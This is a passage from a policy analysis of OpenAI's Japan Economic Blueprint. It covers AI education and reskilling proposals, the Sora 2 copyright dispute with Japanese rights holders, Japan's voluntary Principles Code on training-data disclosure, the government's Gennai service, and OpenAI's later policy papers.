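The fifth recommendation is to teach AI literacy, data science and programming from primary school. Japan was already doing much of this. It has required programming in primary schools since 2020 and a course in information science in high schools since 2022, and the state has paid for a computer or tablet for nearly every pupil. The education ministry issued guidelines on generative AI in schools in 2023 and revised them in December 2024.

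OpenAI proposes adding a way of teaching in which AI serves as a "thinking partner" that builds each child's critical thinking and creativity. It admits in the chapter on sectors that research on how AI affects such skills is at an early stage. To address the risk of over-reliance, it suggests that students check the AI's output and use the AI to find flaws in their own arguments.

This advice is sensible for a university student, but a seven-year-old can hardly follow it. The recommendation covers primary schools across the country and does not repeat the warning. OpenAI's terms set a minimum age of 13 for ChatGPT. Japanese primary school pupils are six to twelve, so they would need a different product or a teacher to operate ChatGPT for them. A trial in a few school districts would have been a better first step than a national rollout.

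The sixth recommendation is a "large-scale public-private reskilling initiative" for people whose jobs AI may change. The Japanese version, which is OpenAI's original wording or close to it, adds that they should learn new skills "enjoyably" (*tanoshiku*). OpenAI names two existing schemes: a benefit that refunds part of a worker's course fees, and grants to employers that train their staff. It does not mention the government's 2022 promise to spend 1 trillion yen on reskilling over five years.

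If that sum were divided among the 22% of workers whose occupations generative AI could easily replace (about 15 million people), each would get about 67,000 yen. That would pay for a short course but not for training in a new profession. OpenAI does not say how many people its initiative should reach or what companies like itself would contribute.

### Public services and other gaps

In the Blueprint's chapter on public services, OpenAI says Japanese authorities still handle about 1.5 billion procedures a year offline, or roughly 12 per resident. Saitama City used AI to match children with nursery places and cut the work from about 1,500 hours to less than one. Aomori Prefecture reduced the time it spends transcribing meetings by 40%. Nerima Ward in Tokyo cut the time needed to decide where to look for a tax debtor's assets from 30 minutes to three.

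These examples are good evidence that AI can save officials time, but weaker evidence that OpenAI's kind of AI can. Two of the sources, one on family register work in Tokyo's Shinagawa Ward and one on small manufacturers, have file names dated May and August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Fujitsu and Kyushu University tested Saitama's nursery system in 2017, and it relies on game theory, not a language model. The figure of 1.5 billion comes from an inventory whose file name is dated July 2022, and some of those procedures may have moved online since.

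None of the six recommendations concerns public services. OpenAI could have proposed common purchasing rules for local authorities, or a target for the 1.5 billion procedures. It does not mention Gennai, the generative AI service that the Digital Agency had already built for government staff. There is no recommendation for small companies either, though they would gain from better-trained workers. This is probably the most serious gap economically, since the large growth estimates depend on much faster adoption.

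The recommendations also include no budgets, new deadlines or investment from OpenAI, and because the Japanese sentences omit their subjects, it is hard to tell who should act. Safety is missing too, although Japan had policies to build on. It opened an AI Safety Institute in February 2024 and, as G7 chair in 2023, led the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that includes testing before release. When OpenAI urges Japan to lead international rule-making, the only rules it discusses are on intellectual property.

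The Blueprint can still be useful. Recommendations that build on existing policy are more likely to be adopted than entirely new ones, and it was published the day after a new prime minister took office. It also tells officials that one of the largest foreign AI developers wants legal certainty on training data, ample power and people who know how to use its products. CBRE reports that data centre developers were already looking beyond Tokyo because they could not get land or electricity there, so OpenAI's advice on regional data centres fits where the market was heading.

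OpenAI could have made the Blueprint more useful by saying how large a subsidy it takes to move a data centre out of Tokyo. In its August 2025 budget request, the government asked for about 1.2 trillion yen of green transformation (GX) support, but the Cabinet Secretariat left the amount for new measures on industrial sites blank while experts worked out the details.

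## How was it received, and what has Japan done since?

The Blueprint attracted little public debate, and the coverage mostly repeated OpenAI's summary. Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines Japan’s AI Blueprint for inclusive economic growth* repeats the 100 trillion yen and 16% figures, lists the three pillars and raises no objections. It also describes the paper slightly too favorably, saying OpenAI suggests that Japan's "ethical and human-centred" innovation could make it a model for responsible AI governance. OpenAI uses the term "Japan model" for its copyright proposal and, in the conclusion, for growth that reaches small firms, rural areas and people of all ages.

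No detailed independent review of the Blueprint seems to have appeared in English or Japanese, so its growth figures went largely unchallenged. Japanese officials and rights holders commented a lot on OpenAI that month, but about its video generator rather than the Blueprint.

### The Sora 2 dispute

OpenAI released Sora 2, which turns a written description into a short video with sound, on 30 September 2025. *Sora 2 is here* (OpenAI, 2025), the announcement, promoted the model's skill at "realistic, cinematic, and anime styles". Its long passage on launching responsibly covers addictive feeds, limits for teenagers and the use of people's faces, but not copyright. People could decide in advance who could use their likeness, but, according to press reports at the time, studios had to ask OpenAI to leave their characters out.

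Videos of famous characters soon spread online, many closely resembling *Dragon Ball*, *Bleach* and *Spirited Away*, according to The Decoder's *Japan warns OpenAI over Sora 2*. Jiji Press' *Japan Urges OpenAI to Address Copyright Issues* (2025) reported that Japan's Cabinet Office asked OpenAI on 6 October to prevent copyright infringement through Sora 2. Minoru Kiuchi, then the minister for intellectual property strategy, announced the request on 10 October, according to the same report. He called anime and manga "irreplaceable treasures", according to Engadget's *Japan asks OpenAI not to infringe on 'irreplaceable' manga and anime content*. OpenAI said it would take preventive measures, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged the complaints.

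Heise online's *Japan admonishes OpenAI for copyright infringement in AI-generated anime videos* reports that Japan had no legal basis for making OpenAI comply with its request, though some politicians pointed to Article 16 of the AI Promotion Act, which allows official investigations. The Act has no penalties, so an investigation could have embarrassed OpenAI but not led to a fine. Two weeks later, OpenAI praised the same Act in the Blueprint as attractive to AI developers.

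On 27 October, five days after the Blueprint came out, the Content Overseas Distribution Association (CODA) sent OpenAI a written request. CODA fights piracy on behalf of Japanese film, music, game and publishing companies. METI and the Agency for Cultural Affairs, whose policies OpenAI builds on in the Blueprint, called for CODA's creation in 2002.

CODA (2025) had found that much of Sora 2's output closely resembled Japanese works, and concluded that OpenAI had trained the model on them. CODA argued that when a model reproduces specific works, the copying during training may itself infringe copyright. It asked OpenAI not to train on its members' works without permission and to respond sincerely to their complaints about the videos. It also rejected the opt-out system, arguing that Japanese law generally requires permission in advance and that a company cannot escape liability by acting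 on later objections.

This argument is strong for the videos, which Article 30-4 does not protect. It is weaker for the training, where the law may not require even an opt-out. To win on training, CODA would probably have to show that OpenAI partly intended Sora 2 to reproduce the works. Close resemblance is evidence of this but not proof. Japanese law may not apply if OpenAI copied the works on servers abroad.

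OpenAI then announced on 24 March 2026 that it would discontinue Sora to simplify its product range, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026). The app went offline on 26 April. OpenAI scheduled the version for software developers to close on 24 September, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI sets two-stage Sora shutdown with app closing April 2026*.

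CODA's complaint about new videos therefore now has little practical importance, though its complaint about training is still relevant. Five days before the app closed, CODA told a government panel that it had been in talks with OpenAI over Sora 2 throughout, according to the minutes in the Cabinet Secretariat's *AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第11回）* (2026) ("Study group on intellectual property rights in the AI era, 11th meeting"). There appears to be no court ruling or published settlement.

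OpenAI had shown elsewhere that it could license characters in advance. Disney had agreed to let Sora users generate Mickey Mouse, Cinderella and other characters, and to take a $1 billion stake in OpenAI. The two companies wound down their partnership when OpenAI dropped Sora.

The dispute makes the Blueprint's promise to balance innovation and creator protection look weak. OpenAI published the paper 16 days after the government's request, yet the paper does not mention Sora, anime, manga or video games. None of the six sectors it covers is entertainment, although CODA expects content to become a major part of Japan's exports. OpenAI wanted Japan to present its copyright system to the world, so the company could at least have said what it would do for the people who make that content.

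### A code on training data

On 25 August 2026 the government adopted a "Principles Code" for generative AI companies. It is not legally binding, but it covers both domestic companies and foreign ones that serve Japan, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Urges AI Firms to Disclose Learning Data* (2026). Companies that accept all or part of it notify the government and publish an outline of how they trained their models. If a company refuses, the government will ask why, but it does not require anyone to reveal trade secrets or sensitive safety information, according to Amber V's *Japan adopts new guidelines urging AI companies to disclose training data* (2026).

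The draft that the panel discussed in April 2026 had three parts:

| Who gets the information | What the company provides |
|---|---|
| The public | An outline of its training methods, its data and its crawlers (the programs that copy web pages), and of how it protects intellectual property |
| Rights holders who are taking or preparing legal action | An answer on whether particular web addresses are in the training data |
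| Users who want to check whether something they generated copies an existing work | A similar answer, if they promise not to use it in legal proceedings |

The government received 2,161 comments on the draft between 26 December 2025 and 26 January 2026. According to one, many creators had closed social media accounts or deleted posts to keep their work out of training data. Other commenters complained that publishing a list of companies would make the code compulsory in practice.

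At the April hearing, the Japan Newspaper Publishers and Editors Association said that some AI companies ignored robots.txt, the file that lists what crawlers should not copy from a website, and that some hid their crawlers' names or obtained articles through other companies. Publishers therefore struggled to gather evidence for a lawsuit. They also had little bargaining power, since a company that can take articles for free has no reason to buy a licence. CODA's representative compared its dealings with American AI developers to a Little League team playing a Major League one.

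The Business Software Alliance (BSA), which represents companies that sell software to other businesses, wanted the government to drop the last two parts of the code. BSA argued that a model does not store its training data, so nobody can trace an output back to a single web address. That is a good reason not to treat a web page's presence in the data as proof of infringement. But rights holders want to know whether the developer collected their page, and the answer depends on the developer's records, not on what the model stores. Panel member Okada asked BSA whether answering was impossible or only difficult in some cases.

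The Japan Intellectual Property Association, which tried to combine the views of AI companies, users and content owners, made a better objection. It doubted that any company would volunteer damaging information to someone preparing to sue it.

The government began accepting notifications on 26 October 2026, and five companies filed that day, according to Akinai (2026), in *生成AIの知財コード、届け出初日は5社 Googleは学習データの個別照会を実施せず* ("Five companies file under generative AI intellectual property code on first day; Google will not answer individual queries on training data"). Google and ABEJA, a Japanese AI company, said they would not answer rights holders' questions about individual web addresses, which supported the association's point. Anyone can read the filings, but officials do not vet them.

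The government's August draft of the code aims to promote progress in generative AI while properly protecting intellectual property, which is almost the same as the stated aim of OpenAI's "Japan model". But the government also asks for disclosure to creators, which OpenAI did not offer. OpenAI had wanted guidelines that made the law more predictable. BSA argued that the code would make it less predictable by adding new expectations to training that Article 30-4 already allows. The code's duties are voluntary, and Japan has kept the flexible law that OpenAI likes.

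This may not last if the largest companies explain rather than comply. Kimi Onoda, the minister for intellectual property strategy, said the government might consider further measures. Fukui, another member of the panel, suggested that even a minimal change in the law could make the code far more effective. The government's annual intellectual property plan from June 2026 also plans for work on stronger civil remedies and on letting rights holders enforce their rights collectively, according to *Japan's 2026 IP plan moves AI copyright, piracy battles into growth strategy* (Sekiguchi, 2026). Accepting the whole code, including the requests about individual web addresses, could help OpenAI avoid a stricter law and would do more for its "Japan model" than another policy paper.

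Other AI developers face the same distrust. Japan Today's *Japan book wholesaler admits selling books to Anthropic* cites an industry source as saying that the parent company of Nippan, a major book wholesaler, has confirmed selling a large number of books to Anthropic. Buying a book does not by itself license a company to train on it, but the company may not need a licence under Article 30-4.

### Gennai and dependence on foreign AI

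OpenAI had an easier relationship with the Digital Agency, which leads the government's move to online services. On 2 October 2025, two days after the launch of Sora 2, OpenAI and the agency announced a "strategic collaboration". The agency would give government staff access to Gennai, which OpenAI (2025) describes as a new tool "powered by OpenAI's advanced AI technology". OpenAI also said that it would explore certification under ISMAP, the government's security assessment programme, and that it had contributed to a pilot for monitoring the Hiroshima AI Process.

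The announcement gives no price, number of users or end date. The agency built Gennai itself, although the announcement could leave the impression that it is an OpenAI product. Because the agency owns the service, it can change the model behind it. The government has since planned to extend Gennai to about 180,000 staff, and at that size the sudden loss of a supplier would disrupt work in many ministries at once.

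The legal publication Lawfare reported in October 2026 that the US Commerce Department had used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. A government ministry outside the US that relied on those models could have lost access to them for almost three weeks.

Japanese experts already had related worries. At the April hearing, Fukui said that if foreign companies complied with the Principles Code only on paper, Japan might leave foreigners in control of its data and of the risks of AI. He said the arrival of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model was one reason those risks were getting more attention. Such concerns strengthen the case for sovereign AI, and Japan gives public support to domestic developers. But a domestic model might not make Japan independent if it ran on imported chips or in a foreign company's data centre.

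The argument for foreign partnerships is partly that the strongest models come from American companies, so a government that used only domestic ones would give its staff weaker tools. BSA added that AI developers will go where the rules are predictable. It warned that if Japan drives them away, training will centre even more on English and Chinese, and Japanese users will benefit less from AI. BSA gave the panel no estimate of this effect, and companies with many Japanese customers would still have a commercial reason to train on Japanese text. But the risk is real for smaller or more specialised models.

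Partnerships can also make the dependence mutual. Hitachi, which makes power grid equipment, signed a memorandum with OpenAI in October 2025 on data centre infrastructure and plans to use OpenAI's models in its own services. OpenAI needs power equipment that is in short supply, so Hitachi has something to bargain with. This is a much better example of what foreign partnerships could do for Japan than anything in the Blueprint, which does not mention Hitachi.

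In practice, Japan is buying from foreign AI companies while supporting its own, the "dual-track" strategy that OpenAI recommended to South Korea but not to Japan. SoftBank likewise sells OpenAI's technology through their joint venture while developing Japanese models through its subsidiary SB Intuitions, one of the five companies that filed under the Principles Code on the first day.

### Agreement or influence?

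Japan adopted its first AI Basic Plan in December 2025 and a second version in July 2026. The government also has a Japan Growth Strategy and a roadmap for roughly 370 trillion yen of investment through 2040, which is far more ambitious than anything the Blueprint recommends. OpenAI and the government agree that Japan should use more AI and invest heavily in growth.

There is little sign that OpenAI caused any of this. The AI Promotion Act had already provided for a national AI plan, and the main policies on data centres, schools and retraining were also older than the Blueprint, so Japan could have followed most of its advice without being influenced by it.

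No Japanese government document seems to cite the paper. The statement of purpose in the August draft of the Principles Code, for example, refers to the AI Promotion Act and to the "comply or explain" codes used in corporate governance. OpenAI may have persuaded officials in private meetings, which would leave few traces.

Copyright is a better test of the Blueprint's influence than data centres or schools, because the government took a new step on copyright after the Blueprint came out. That step was towards disclosure, which rights holders had wanted and OpenAI had not proposed. Sora 2 may well have influenced Japanese policy more than the Blueprint did, though officials had broader reasons to act, and newspapers had been asking for protection for three years.

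### OpenAI's later proposals

OpenAI called the Blueprint a "living framework" but does not seem to have revised it. Its web page is still dated 22 October 2025. By contrast, OpenAI published a second edition of its EU blueprint after nine months.

OpenAI's general policy advice has changed more. In April 2026 it published "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age". According to Hong, a reporter at the South Korean site DigitalToday, the paper proposes strong government intervention, an overhaul of the tax system and a four-day working week. It also proposes stronger safety nets and a public wealth fund that would give citizens a share of the returns from AI. OpenAI argues that democratic societies should design their economic future together as they prepare for superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people.

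OpenAI's later proposals are hard to reconcile with the Blueprint. In October 2025 OpenAI told Japan that AI would bring "innovation that lifts everyone" as long as people had access to it and learned to use it. Six months later OpenAI proposed new taxes and public ownership, which make sense only if the gains might otherwise go to too few people. The Daiwa economists whose growth figure OpenAI used had already warned of wider inequality in 2024. Japan has an ageing population and many clerical workers, so it would have as much use for advice on taxes and safety nets as any country.

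In June 2026 OpenAI published a broader policy agenda, whose headings include the safety and security of advanced models, the protection of young people, deepfakes and the transition for workers (OpenAI, 2026). The Blueprint has no recommendation on the first three, and for workers it recommends only a retraining scheme. Copyright, the subject on which OpenAI most wanted Japan to lead the world, is not among the agenda's headings.
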